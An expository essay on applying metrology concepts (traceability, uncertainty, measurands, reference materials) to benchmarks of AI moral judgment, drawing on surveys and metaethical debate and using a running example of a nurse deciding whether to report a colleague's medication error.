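# Building traceable reference standards for evaluating AI moral judgment without ground truth

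## What is a reference standard, and what do moral tests of AI use in its place?

Researchers test the moral judgment of AI systems mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A typical question describes a situation and asks for a verdict, such as "permissible" or "wrong". For example, a nurse might ask an AI system whether to report a colleague's medication error that harmed nobody. One person might answer that hospitals learn from such errors only if staff report all of them. Another might think that a quiet word with the colleague would do as much good with less harm.

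To score a model on this case, someone first describes it in a few sentences and fixes the permitted answers, say "must report" and "may stay silent". A group of people then each choose an answer, and the makers of the benchmark combine these choices into a single label, for instance by taking the majority. The model under test is given the same case and gets a point if its answer matches the label. A model that gets 80 points on 100 such cases scores 80%.

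The labels here stand in for ground truth, meaning an answer that people accept as correct independently of the test. The product of 17 and 23 has such an answer, and the label records it. It is much less clear that the label for the nurse's question records anything beyond the opinions of the people who gave it. Philosophers dispute whether a moral truth lies behind such opinions, but the score is the same whether or not one does.

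Metrology, the science of measurement, deals with the related problem of making numbers from different places and instruments comparable. It usually does this with a reference standard, something with a documented value and a stated uncertainty that people can compare their own instruments against. Looking first at a measurement that has all the parts makes it easier to see what moral tests lack.

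### Anchoring an ordinary measurement

Suppose a kitchen scale shows 1,030 g for some flour. Weighing the flour again on the same scale won't reveal whether that figure is right. To check it, someone has to put a known mass on the scale, which raises the question of how anyone knows that mass.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains how this works for shop scales in *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?* State inspectors test each scale with "field standard" weights, usually of 1, 2 and 5 pounds plus some smaller ones. Moisture and wear can change these weights slightly, so a state or local laboratory periodically compares them with a better-kept set of working standards. The laboratory calibrates the working standards against reference weights from NIST, and sends those reference weights back from time to time for comparison with the official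 kilogram. The same chain would work for a kitchen scale if its owner could borrow one of the inspector's weights.

Every comparison in the chain adds some uncertainty, so the shop scale is less certain than the laboratory's weights. How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on how people will use the result. The added uncertainty hardly matters for most groceries, but it does for truffles at $1,000 a pound, where an error of a hundredth of a pound costs somebody $10.

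At the top of the chain, the Planck constant, a constant of nature, has defined the kilogram since 2019. But since March 2023, according to NIST's *Calibration of Mass Standards*, laboratories have worked from a "consensus value" that experts determine from measurements and adopt by international agreement. This value is 0.007 mg below the mass of the old metal prototype, with an uncertainty of ±0.020 mg. So even mass, one of the best-anchored quantities, depends in practice on a value that people agreed to use.

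These terms come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, maintains the vocabulary, and the third edition is JCGM (2012). The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a decision to put a draft of the fourth edition to a vote of the member organisations. The draft keeps the old definition of measurement uncertainty because the working groups could not agree on a new one.

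The *measurand* is the quantity someone intends to measure. A careless description of the measurand causes disagreements. In an example from JCGM, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C. The rod has a different length at 23 °C, so anyone who measures it at that temperature must correct the result. If nobody had specified the temperature, two careful people could report different lengths without either making a mistake.

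*Calibration* establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the values a reference supplies, including the uncertainties in both. First, the owner of the kitchen scale puts a 1,000 g reference weight on it and notes that the display shows 1,030 g. Then the owner uses this relation to turn later readings into results, for example by subtracting 30 g from readings close to 1,030 g. Many people use the word to mean adjusting the instrument, but calibration doesn't require adjustment, so a calibrated scale may still show the wrong number as long as its owner knows the size of the error.

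A result has *metrological traceability* when an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations links it to a stated reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. Traceability is a property of results, so a weight isn't traceable just because it came from a good laboratory. The JCGM warns that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for a given purpose, and that someone may have made a mistake in producing it.

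A *reference material* is a stable, uniform material for calibrating or checking instruments. JCGM lists, for example, a set of solutions of the hormone cortisol in human serum, each with a certified value and an uncertainty. Much of such a material's usefulness comes from its documentation. In laboratory medicine, according to Theodorsson (2022, *Glossary*), the producer of a certified material issues a certificate that states its values and confirms that the producer followed the procedures needed to make them valid and traceable. The value that the producer officially gives the material is its *assigned value*. For a moral test, the counterpart would be a set of cases with documented values.

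*Measurement uncertainty* is the spread of values that one can reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the available information. In a result of "1,000 g, give or take 5 g", the uncertainty is the 5 g. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether results of 1,000 g and 1,004 g really differ. The 5 g must also include any uncertainty about the reference weight itself.

*Precision* is the closeness of repeated readings to one another. *Trueness* is the closeness of their long-run average to a reference value. In an invented example, someone weighs the same 1,000 g weight five times on each of two scales. The first shows 1,030 g every time, so it is very precise, but its readings are 30 g too high. The second shows 980, 1,015, 1,005, 990 and 1,010 g. These readings are less precise, but they average exactly 1,000 g. The scale's owner can check its precision by weighing any bag of flour repeatedly,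 but needs a reference to check its trueness.

### The reference answers in moral tests

*Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar that appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026, is the best overview of how researchers score moral judgment in language models. The team searched scholarly databases between March and July 2025, with some help from AI search tools. They kept papers from 2020 onwards that tested language models empirically and proposed or applied a method for evaluating morality or moral reasoning. They excluded purely theoretical papers and some that focused narrowly on alignment or a model's cultural identity. They then followed citations backwards and forwards for six rounds, until they found nothing new.

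This left 69 papers. Two date from 2020 and 34 from 2024, and the field doubles in size about every 14 months, by the authors' estimate. In all but one, models give verdicts on cases. Sixty-six use a fixed set of cases, ranging from 8 medical ethics vignettes to over 97,000 variants of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram towards fewer people. More than half use artificial dilemmas of this kind. Only 14 use cases drawn from the real world.

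Of the 69 papers, 52 (75%) compare the models' judgments with some reference answer. 28 papers (41%) check consistency, or whether a model judges similarly when it gets the same question again or a similar case. Only 10 (15%) test whether a verdict falls within acceptable moral bounds, even if it doesn't match a particular answer. The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper can do more than one of these. The 15% figure may be too high, since Snoswell and colleagues describe the test for an acceptable range as "still untouched" in their discussion, which is hard to reconcile with their own count of ten papers. Perhaps those ten touch on the idea without developing it, but such tests are rare either way.

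In metrological terms, the consistency studies come closest to checking precision. They need no reference answer, which is very useful where people disagree. The analogy is a little loose, because variation in a model's answers can come from the model as well as from the test. Consistent answers can also be wrong, like the readings of the scale that always shows 1,030 g. A model that tells every nurse to hide every error would do perfectly on a consistency test.

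The 52 papers that use reference answers attempt something more like a check of trueness, so the source of the answers matters a lot. Many come from crowds, typically paid online workers who label cases. Others come from experts, as in the study with the 8 medical ethics vignettes, where a panel judged a model's output. Researchers also take material from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and other members vote on who was in the wrong, and use the votes as labels.

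These groups differ in ways that matter for the nurse's case. Paid labellers may spend a few seconds on it and know nothing about hospitals. Members of an ethics panel probably know the reporting rules, so they may share a professional outlook that patients or junior nurses do not. Forum members choose which posts to vote on. Nobody has shown that any of these groups is the right one to ask, and a benchmark that uses one group's judgments will reflect that group's outlook.

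After choosing a group of labellers, a benchmark's makers still have to combine many answers into one. Snoswell and colleagues point out that different ways of combining judgments give different results, and that there is no agreed way to choose among them. Suppose six out of ten labellers say that the nurse must report the error (again, invented numbers). Under majority rule, the label is "must report". If the makers instead keep only cases on which at least 70% of the labellers agree, they drop this case from the benchmark, even though the votes are the same.

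Combined judgments can contradict each other even when each person's judgments are consistent. Suppose the nurse must report the error if and only if harmless errors fall under the reporting duty and that duty falls on the nurse, not the colleague. Ana accepts both points and concludes that the nurse must report. Ben accepts only the first and Chloe only the second, so both conclude that the nurse may stay silent. Two of the three people accept each point, but two also reject the conclusion that follows from both points. A benchmark that used majority votes to set the answers to all three questions would have an inconsistent answer key.

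Snoswell and colleagues conclude from problems like these that ground truth is out of reach in moral evaluation except in extreme cases. They would rather test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it can give adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Reasonableness seems closer to what the nurse wants from an adviser than agreement with a crowd does. But testing for it still requires a reference, because someone has to decide where the acceptable range ends and which cases count as similar.

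### Two scores of 80%

In an invented example, two moral benchmarks both contain the nurse case. Benchmark A uses labels from online workers, who chose "may stay silent". Benchmark B uses labels from a panel of hospital ethicists, who chose "must report". The same model scores 80% on each. The equal scores don't show that the two tests confirm one another, because their labels for the nurse case conflict.

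Two benchmarks can give a model the same score of 80% even when their answer keys differ. Suppose both contain the same 100 cases with two permitted answers, and the model gives the same answers both times. It then disagrees with each key on 20 cases. If these are the same 20 cases, the keys are identical, but if none of them overlap, the keys differ on 40 of the 100 cases. The scores are the same in both situations, so a reader can't tell from them alone whether the keys agree.

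Scores are even harder to compare when the benchmarks use different cases, as they usually do. Benchmark A might consist of easy questions on which nearly everyone agrees, and B of hard ones on which the panel split six to five. A score of 80% on A would then suggest that the model has some strange moral views, while the same score on B would mostly mean that it sided with a narrow majority. Neither score is reported with an uncertainty, although chance in the selection of 100 cases would alone shift it by several points in either direction.

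Metrologists call results *metrologically comparable* if they are traceable to the same reference. The results don't have to be close to each other, or even of a similar size. JCGM gives the example of the distance between Paris and London and the distance between the Earth and the Moon, which are comparable because both trace back to the metre. The two scores of 80% are not comparable in this sense, even though they are the same number, because they don't trace back to a common reference.

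If everyone adopted benchmark A, scores would be easier to compare, but that would not be enough. It would be like everyone in a village using the same uncalibrated scale. People elsewhere could not relate their results to the village's, and nobody would notice if the scale drifted.

"Measurement" may also be the wrong word. Verdicts such as "must report" and "may stay silent" are categories without magnitude, which metrologists call nominal properties. Blood group is another example. JCGM states that measurement does not apply to nominal properties. The share of cases on which a model agrees with a reference comes from counting and does have a magnitude, but it may not be what people want to know about a moral adviser.

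### Calls for metrology in AI evaluation

People who study AI evaluation as a whole have made similar complaints. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the field "has little in the way of metrology" and describes it as a wild west of incomparable results. The paper is a short programme for future work and includes no count of how many evaluations fall short. Perrier also acknowledges that AI is harder to measure than a material such as flour, because systems change with further training, their behaviour depends heavily on context, and researchers must infer properties such as alignment from indirect signs. Perrier expects the methods of psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, to suit behaviour better than those of physical metrology, and moral judgment would surely count as behaviour.

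*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is stronger evidence of opinion among researchers, because it grew out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, who commented on several drafts. It observes that researchers have only recently begun to study metrology for assessing AI risk, and that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It argues that better metrology would make comparisons between AI systems more reliable. It covers risk assessment and doesn't discuss moral benchmarks separately.

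In the neighbouring field of AI safety testing, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or only on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Such benchmarks typically report a single figure, like the invented 80%, with no confidence interval to show how far chance might have moved the result. Moral benchmarks are unlikely to do much better, though the review doesn't establish that.

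The calls have continued. In medicine, *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes that clinical AI, like other clinical instruments, be calibrated and shown to be fit for its purpose before use on patients. Metrologists have also taken an interest. The JCGM minutes mention a November 2025 workshop on AI, where one of the committee's working groups heard four experts from national measurement institutes. The participants saw a need for terms that both communities recognise and considered uncertainty relevant when AI systems classify things. The draft of the new Vocabulary also gives more space to nominal properties, which may be useful for verdicts.

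The work described so far calls for metrology and offers some first ideas about it. No complete reference standard for moral evaluation is known. Snoswell and colleagues report none among the 69 papers they reviewed, although their searches ended in July 2025 and the field is growing quickly. A complete standard would include cases with assigned values, a stated uncertainty for each value, a record of who supplied the judgments and how they were combined, and a procedure for calibrating other tests against the result. Existing moral benchmarks offer a start with their cases and labels, but the labels fall far short of assigned values.

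## Can there be a standard if people disagree about the right answer?

The labels in a moral benchmark would be more than opinions if they recorded the morally correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no labels can do this, so it is impossible to benchmark how ethical an AI system is. If they are right, better documentation won't solve the problem, because a reference standard for moral judgment would still contain values for something that nobody can measure.

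### The impossibility argument

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that shows people unavoidable car accidents and asks which of two outcomes they find more acceptable. Players choose, for instance, between sparing passengers and sparing pedestrians, or between sparing the young and the elderly. A company could test the software of a self-driving car by checking how closely its choices match the players' average answers. Suppose the software scores well, and the company advertises the car as more ethical than a competitor's. LaCroix and Luccioni think that the score doesn't support the advertisement. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

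1. A benchmark for ethics has to compare a model's verdicts with the morally correct ones.
2. Morally correct verdicts of the kind it needs exist only if some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks.
3. Even then, the makers of the benchmark have to know which claims those are.
4. Philosophers dispute whether there are such truths, so AI researchers can't take them for granted.
5. The data that researchers actually have describe what some people say, and it doesn't follow that anyone ought to act that way.
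6. So the score measures agreement with those people, not how ethical the model is.

The fifth step is the old point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". If nine out of ten nurses (an invented figure) said they would keep quiet about a harmless error, we would know only what most nurses say they would do. To conclude that the nurse in our example ought to keep quiet, we would need a further premise, such as that nurses are usually right about these things. LaCroix and Luccioni note that several of the Moral Machine's creators later proposed a voting-based system for ethical decisions, which needs such a premise.

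They recommend that researchers talk about "values" instead of "ethics". Values always belong to someone, so a researcher who claims that a model is aligned with certain values has to say whose they are.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a related distinction more formally. One task is to predict P(*j* | *q*, *π*), which is how often the members of a population *π* would give each judgment *j* on a moral question *q*. The other is to derive a judgment on *q* from the principles of a moral theory *T*, with a valid justification. A model can do well at one and badly at the other. It might correctly predict that most nurses would report the error but be unable to give a valid argument for reporting it, or it might argue validly from a theory that most nurses reject. Kierans and colleagues complain that researchers often test something close to the first ability and describe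 the result as the second. This is a failure of construct validity, since the test doesn't measure the concept it is supposed to measure. Neither task requires anyone to know the moral truth, because the answers come from a population or a theory.

LaCroix and Luccioni think that if there are no moral facts, we can have accurate data about preferences or conventions but not about morality. One might object that labels can be accurate even when the things they name don't exist. A vision system can learn to tell unicorns from zebras, although there are no unicorns. They reply that the pictures of unicorns are real, and that people agree on what counts as a unicorn. This reply seems right, but they concede a lot by accepting that it may be possible to benchmark social conventions, as long as nobody mistakes these for ethics.

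"Impossible" is also too strong a word for what the six steps establish. If there are no moral facts, a benchmark of moral correctness is impossible. But LaCroix and Luccioni say they are not arguing about whether moral facts exist, only that researchers may not assume they do. It follows that researchers can't justifiably claim to have measured ethics, which is a weaker conclusion. In an earlier draft, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) wrote that metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, would show why benchmarking ethical behaviour is impossible. In the published version, they replaced this with the claim that metaethics shows how people take substantive claims about ethics for granted, but they kept "impossible" in the abstract.

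They have a separate argument for the stronger conclusion that a benchmark for ethics would fail even if moral facts existed. The world contains a practically endless number of rare situations, no dataset can cover them all, and a model that meets a new one may do serious harm. This is a good reason to doubt that a high score will carry over to new cases, but it applies to tests of driving or medical diagnosis too, and few people conclude that those tests measure nothing. A set of reference weights doesn't include every possible mass either, but a scale that is right at 1 kg and at 2 kg is probably about right at 1.5 kg. The worry is more serious for moral cases, because nobody knows what lies "between" two of them, or whether a model that handles both will handle a third.

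### Which views of ethics accept the premises

The argument assumes that a benchmark needs moral realism. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* breaks realism into three claims: moral judgments can be true or false, some of them are true, and their truth doesn't depend on human attitudes or practices. Most realists add that we can know some of these truths. Each rival view rejects a different part of this. The last column gives the share of philosophers who accept or lean towards each view in PhilPeople's 2020 *Survey Results*. About 1,000 people answered this question, and they could choose more than one view.

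| View | Can moral claims be true or false? | Are some true? | Independently of people? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Yes | Yes | Yes | 32% (naturalist), 27% (non-naturalist) |
| Constructivism | Yes | Yes | No, truth depends on what people would agree to under ideal conditions | 21% |
| Relativism | Yes | Yes | No, truth depends on the standards of a person or group | Not offered |
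| Expressivism | No, they express attitudes | – | – | 11% |
| Error theory | Yes | No | – | 5% |

Realists accept that a benchmark of ethics needs moral truths that are independent of people, and they believe such truths exist. Error theorists and expressivists agree that it needs them but deny that they exist. Constructivists and relativists can deny that it needs them, because they think a verdict can be correct without being independent of people. All of them can accept that what people should do doesn't follow from a survey of opinions alone.

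On a simpler question in the same survey, 62% of the philosophers who responded favoured realism and 26% favoured anti-realism. So LaCroix and Luccioni are right that the matter is contested, although the view they accuse AI researchers of assuming is the majority view in that group.

We could be certain that moral realism is true and still not know which moral answers are right. In the trolley problem, 63% of the philosophers would divert the trolley towards one person to save five, and 13% would not. When saving the five means pushing a man off a footbridge, 22% would push him and 56% would not. LaCroix has argued that such dilemmas have no right answer by design, since philosophers invented them to bring out tensions between theories. Most of the respondents seem to disagree, because they picked an answer when asked what one *ought* to do. But they didn't all pick the same one, and a realist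 writing an answer key would have to say which of them were wrong.

### Four meanings of "no ground truth"

People who say that morality has no ground truth may mean that there are no moral facts, that nobody can certify them, that several answers are acceptable, or just that people disagree. These claims have very different consequences for a reference standard. The invented vote from earlier, in which six out of ten labellers said that the nurse must report the error, can illustrate the differences.

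If there are no moral facts, six people who choose one answer are no closer to an independent truth than four who choose another. A standard could still record how many people chose each answer, with an uncertainty that reflects the small size of the group. It would be a standard for what people think, and it couldn't be used to measure the error of the group as a whole because there would be no correct answer to compare with.

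Suppose instead that there are moral facts, but nobody can certify them. Then the majority is right or wrong, and we can't tell which. Nobody has direct access to the true mass of a weight either, but laboratories can measure it by quite different methods and see whether the results agree. For moral judgments, it is hard to think of a check that doesn't rely on other moral judgments.

How far this problem reaches depends on what knowledge requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) discusses the philosopher Sarah McGrath's principle that your belief isn't knowledge if someone disagrees with you and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than that you are. That would rule out certified answers on hotly disputed questions such as capital punishment, but not on claims that nearly everyone accepts, such as that pain is bad or that parents should look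 after their children. On this view, a standard could have certified values for some cases and none for others.

If several answers are acceptable, neither the six nor the four have made a mistake, and the problem is the single label. A model that tells the nurse to have a quiet word with the colleague would lose a point for an acceptable answer. The assigned value should then be a set of answers. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes several reasonable decisions coexisting "within a bounded moral space", and cites dilemmas about allocating scarce resources as a clear example. Moral realists can accept this too, and some grant that certain moral questions have no uniquely correct answer because the terms are vague or the values can't be ranked against one another. A difficulty for them is that competent people hold confident, opposing views on the questions that supposedly have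 no uniquely correct answer, when one would expect such people to notice this and be less confident.

The vote shows only that people disagree, and there could still be one correct answer that all of them could find. Many moral disputes come from disagreement about non-moral facts. Some labellers may think that reports of harmless errors prevent harmful ones, while others think that nobody reads them. Self-interest, prejudice and lack of reflection also contribute. Or the labellers may be picturing different hospitals, one where a report leads to clearer drug labels and one where it gets the colleague fired, in which case they may not disagree at all. The makers of a standard could give everyone the same facts and more time, and see how much disagreement remains.

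Some moral disagreements would probably persist even under ideal conditions for thinking about them. Philosophers call these disagreements *radical*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of psychological research on violence in the American South, where a "culture of honor" permits harsh responses to minor insults. A group of philosophers tentatively concluded that this difference from the North doesn't come from ignorance of the facts or other obvious distortions. Nobody has a good estimate of how much moral disagreement is radical.

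LaCroix and Luccioni's argument requires doubts about whether moral facts exist or whether we can know them, because disagreement alone isn't enough to support it. In *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, Enoch finds that some arguments from disagreement against realism can be dismissed fairly easily, and that others challenge realism without refuting it.

### Replies to the argument

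A realist can treat a benchmark as fallible evidence. In an invented example, a panel labels 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and gets 10 wrong. A model agrees with the panel on 80 cases. If all 10 wrong labels are among the 20 on which the model disagrees, the model is right on 90 cases. If the model repeats all 10 mistakes, it is right on only 70. A score of 80% therefore shows that the model is right on between 70% and 90% of the cases. A morally perfect model would score 90%, while a model that repeated the panel's mistakes and was right on every other case would score 100%.

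The calculation only works if we know that 10 labels are wrong, which we can't find out without the correct answers. A realist can say that careful, impartial and well-informed people are probably wrong less often than others, and can point to disputes that have largely ended, such as the one about slavery. This makes it reasonable to give the panel's view some weight, but the realist can't say how much without a figure for the panel's error.

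Defenders of reasonable pluralism don't need to know the correct answer to a case, because they only want to rule out unreasonable answers. Snoswell and colleagues would rather test for reasonableness than for truth, and they base this on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought people should aim at cooperation in a society where they hold different moral views and nobody has access to the truth. We can cooperate with someone we disagree with if their views are reasonable and we can predict how they will respond to moral considerations. Snoswell and colleagues want an AI adviser to meet both conditions and also to be *steerable*, meaning that its users or their community can move its judgments within the acceptable range.

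Someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, which is also a moral question, but probably an easier one. People who can't agree on whether the nurse must report the error may easily agree that the nurse must not alter the patient's chart to hide it. However, a test that only rules out terrible answers can't be used to rank two decent models.

Haas and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Nature*. They name three obstacles to testing the moral competence of AI: morality varies across cultures and domains, models may repeat answers from their training data, and moral verdicts depend on many features of the context. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of coauthor Joshua May's university, they suggest that a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures may be necessary. But they define moral competence as producing morally appropriate outputs on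 the basis of morally relevant considerations, which presupposes that some outputs are better than others.

One kind of test in their approach needs very little agreement about verdicts. Testers change one detail of a case at a time and check whether the model responds only to the details that matter. For example, planning a surprise party makes it more acceptable to deceive one's spouse, but the day of the week makes no difference. In the nurse's case, testers could vary whether the colleague has made the same error before, which seems relevant, and the colleague's hair colour, which does not. People on both sides of the dispute could accept a reference that specified only which of these details should matter. Someone would still have to decide which details are relevant, and cultures may differ on some of them, such as the colleague's seniority.

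Constructivists reply that a moral answer can be correct because the right procedure leads to it. The best-known procedure is Rawls's *original position*, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own sex, religion or place in society, so they can't favour themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard contrasts two views of such procedures. One is that a procedure is correct because it tracks moral facts that exist independently of it. Korsgaard defends the other view, that there are correct answers only because there are correct procedures for reaching them.

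This suits a reference standard well, because its makers can specify and document a procedure. They might ask panelists to decide what the nurse should do as if they didn't know whether they would be the nurse, the colleague or the next patient. But real people can only imagine such ignorance, and may do it badly, so their answer may differ from the one the ideal procedure would yield. Rawls also meant the original position for the basic institutions of a society whose citizens already accept liberal values, not for medication errors. And constructivists disagree about the procedure. Korsgaard holds that moral reasoning has to follow Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles that everyone could act on, while followers of Hume or Aristotle have other accounts.

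### Gratuitous cruelty and the nurse's question

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether it would be all right to kill a stranger for fun. The philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau include the claim that such killing is wrong among the "moral fixed points", which they believe are true because of what the concepts mean. On their view, anyone who denies the claim fails to grasp a concept, a little like someone who thinks a bachelor can be married. If they are right, at least one label in the answer key is almost certain to be correct.

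Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, disagrees with Cuneo and Shafer-Landau. Error theorists deny that killing for fun is wrong because they deny that anything is wrong. They share Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's concept of wrongness, but after trying to find a place for moral properties in the world, they conclude that there are none. They may be mistaken, but Ingram argues that their mistake isn't about concepts. So even in this case, the label "wrong" lacks the kind of proof we have for the product of 17 and 23.

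Which metaethical view is correct hardly matters for the standard. A realist would label the killing "wrong" because that is true, and a constructivist because any plausible procedure would reach that conclusion. A pluralist would place approval of it outside the range of acceptable answers. Expressivists and error theorists could use the same label to record an attitude that nearly everyone shares. An error theorist would presumably be as alarmed as anyone else by a model that recommended murder. The assigned value is the same on every view, although the views differ about what it represents. The case is a useful check for serious faults, but it is much less useful for comparing models that all pass it.

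The views differ on the nurse's question. A realist may think there is one correct answer, but can't show that the panel has found it. A pluralist would probably accept both reporting the error and speaking to the colleague first, and exclude altering the chart. The constructivist's answer depends on the procedure, and the relativist's on whose standards count. Hospital rules might settle what the nurse's employer requires, but people can still ask whether the rules are right. A single label of "must report" therefore shows only which answer a particular panel gave, by six votes to four, after following a particular procedure, not which answer is morally correct.

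### What people can claim with a score

LaCroix and Luccioni's objection therefore succeeds against any score presented as a measure of moral correctness, because either no such quantity exists or nobody can show that the labels capture it in the cases where people want help. The objection doesn't apply to a score relative to a named reference. "This model agrees with the hospital's ethics panel on 80 of 100 cases" is true or false whatever the nature of ethics. Metrological traceability likewise requires a link to a stated reference, and its definition doesn't mention moral truth.

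The trouble returns when people act on the score. A hospital that lets the model advise nurses because it agrees with the panel assumes that the panel's judgments ought to guide nurses. That may be sensible if the panel knows the work and has heard from patients, but 80% agreement is not evidence for it, and someone has to defend it separately. If the vendor advertises the model as "80% ethical", or as more ethical than a rival that scored 75%, it makes the same mistake as the car company.

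Naming the panel matters more in some cases than in others. Almost any panel would condemn killing for fun, so it makes little practical difference whether a report on the model uses "wrong" or "wrong according to this panel". On the nurse's question, another panel might well have voted the other way, so readers can do very little with the result unless they know which panel voted.

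## What exactly would be measured?

Evaluators who name their panel still have to specify what they measured. "Agrees with the hospital's ethics panel on 80 of 100 cases" is a count of matching verdicts. The nurse may care more about whether the model noticed that the patient doesn't know about the error, or whether it would tell the colleague the opposite. These are different measurands, and evaluators have to choose one before preparing reference cases, because a case that suits one may be useless for another. For example, a case that splits the panel evenly has no majority verdict for a model to match, but it is a good test of whether the model can represent both sides.

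### From a broad concept to a number

Social scientists have had this problem for decades with concepts such as democracy and ideology. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI researchers borrow a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The *background concept* is everything that people might mean by a term. The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition, including which observations would count under it. The *instrument* consists of the questions, labeller instructions, scoring rules and other procedures that produce a number. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

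Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. To systematise it, researchers might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list some linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They might then define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. They build the instrument only after this, and have to decide, for example, whether linguists, members of the groups or paid online workers will count the patterns.

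This order makes it easier to see what has gone wrong. If the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, the definition is at fault, and more careful counting won't help. If the list is fine, the fault may lie in the instrument, as when labellers overlook half of the insults. The order also lets more people take part, because patients and nurses can argue about a definition of good moral advice, but few will want to read a scoring script. Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers have neglected the debate about definitions in particular.

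According to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), some moral benchmarks take their scenarios from moral theories such as utilitarianism, while others start from what people say, for instance in crowdsourced judgments or on Reddit. Both kinds produce a score for "moral judgment", but the scores have different measurands, since a model can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

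*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses mathematics to explain why construct validity matters. People care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular set of problems. Nobody can check a score directly against the concept, so researchers look for indirect signs. Tests of the same concept should rank models similarly (*convergent validity*), and tests of different concepts should rank them less similarly (*discriminant validity*).

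Ethics benchmarks do badly on both. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings from the 48 that gave usable results. Rankings on ethics benchmarks correlated more strongly with rankings on benchmarks of capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, than with each other. The paper also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions. Giving each model separate ability scores for an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark improved the predictions only slightly, about as much as it did for two capability benchmarks. A high ethics score may therefore depend heavily on a general ability to work out the expected answer.

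Part of this may be because the benchmark makers mean different things by "ethics", and each benchmark may measure its maker's version well. Desai and colleagues admit that when a concept is underspecified, they can't tell whether the measurement failed or people disagree about the concept. A reference standard built on the same undefined concept would have the same problem.

### Five things a test could count

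A moral score could represent at least five different measurands. In an invented example, ten hospital staff judge the nurse's case. Six choose "must report" and four choose "may stay silent". Researchers then give the case to a model ten times, in slightly different words. It answers "must report" nine times and "may stay silent" once. Its explanations mention the hospital's rules and the chance of preventing later errors, but not the patient's interest in knowing or what might happen to the colleague.

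| Measurand | Definition | Result for the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a named population | Share of cases on which the model's usual answer matches that of most people in a stated group | 1 point out of 1 |
| Agreement with a distribution of views | Overlap between the model's spread of answers and the group's | 70% |
| Recognition of relevant considerations | Share of the morally relevant features of a case that the model picks out | 2 out of 4 |
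| Consistency across equivalent cases | Share of equivalent versions that get the model's usual answer | 90% |
| Staying within a reasonable range | Share of answers that informed, reasonable people could accept | 100% if silence is acceptable, otherwise 90% |

The same ten answers look perfect by one definition and mediocre by another, although nobody has made an error in scoring them.

**Agreement with a named population** is the easiest to explain, and benchmarks with majority labels come closest to measuring it. But it doesn't capture how divided people were, so a model earns the same point for agreeing with six people out of ten as for agreeing with all ten.

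**Agreement with a distribution** takes into account how the staff's answers were split. One way to score it is to take the smaller of the staff's share and the model's share for each answer, then add these up. The staff chose "must report" 60% of the time and the model 90%, so the smaller share is 60%. For "may stay silent" it is 10%, so the score is 70%. A model that always answered "must report" would score 60%, while one that split its answers six to four would score 100%.

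These two goals conflict. The model that always says "must report" agrees with a randomly chosen member of staff 60% of the time, while the one that mirrors the staff agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Rewarding a model for agreeing with individual people therefore pushes it to give the majority answer every time. Something like this may happen in practice. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes a test of 52 models on the Moral Machine's accident dilemmas. GPT-4's preferences were nearly absolute, above 0.9 on a scale of preference strength, where people's were moderate, at about 0.6.

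But it isn't clear that an adviser should reproduce the distribution of people's answers. The nurse asks once and needs one answer. A model that matched the staff perfectly would tell four nurses out of ten that they may stay silent, and chance would decide which four. The model could instead tell each nurse that about six in ten colleagues would report the error. This is useful, but the nurse would still have to decide what to do.

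**Recognition of relevant considerations** is closer to what people want from a thoughtful friend. Measuring it requires a list of those considerations. Experts might write the list, but they may disagree about what belongs on it. A model could also mention everything on the list and still give bad advice, such as recommending that someone alter the patient's chart.

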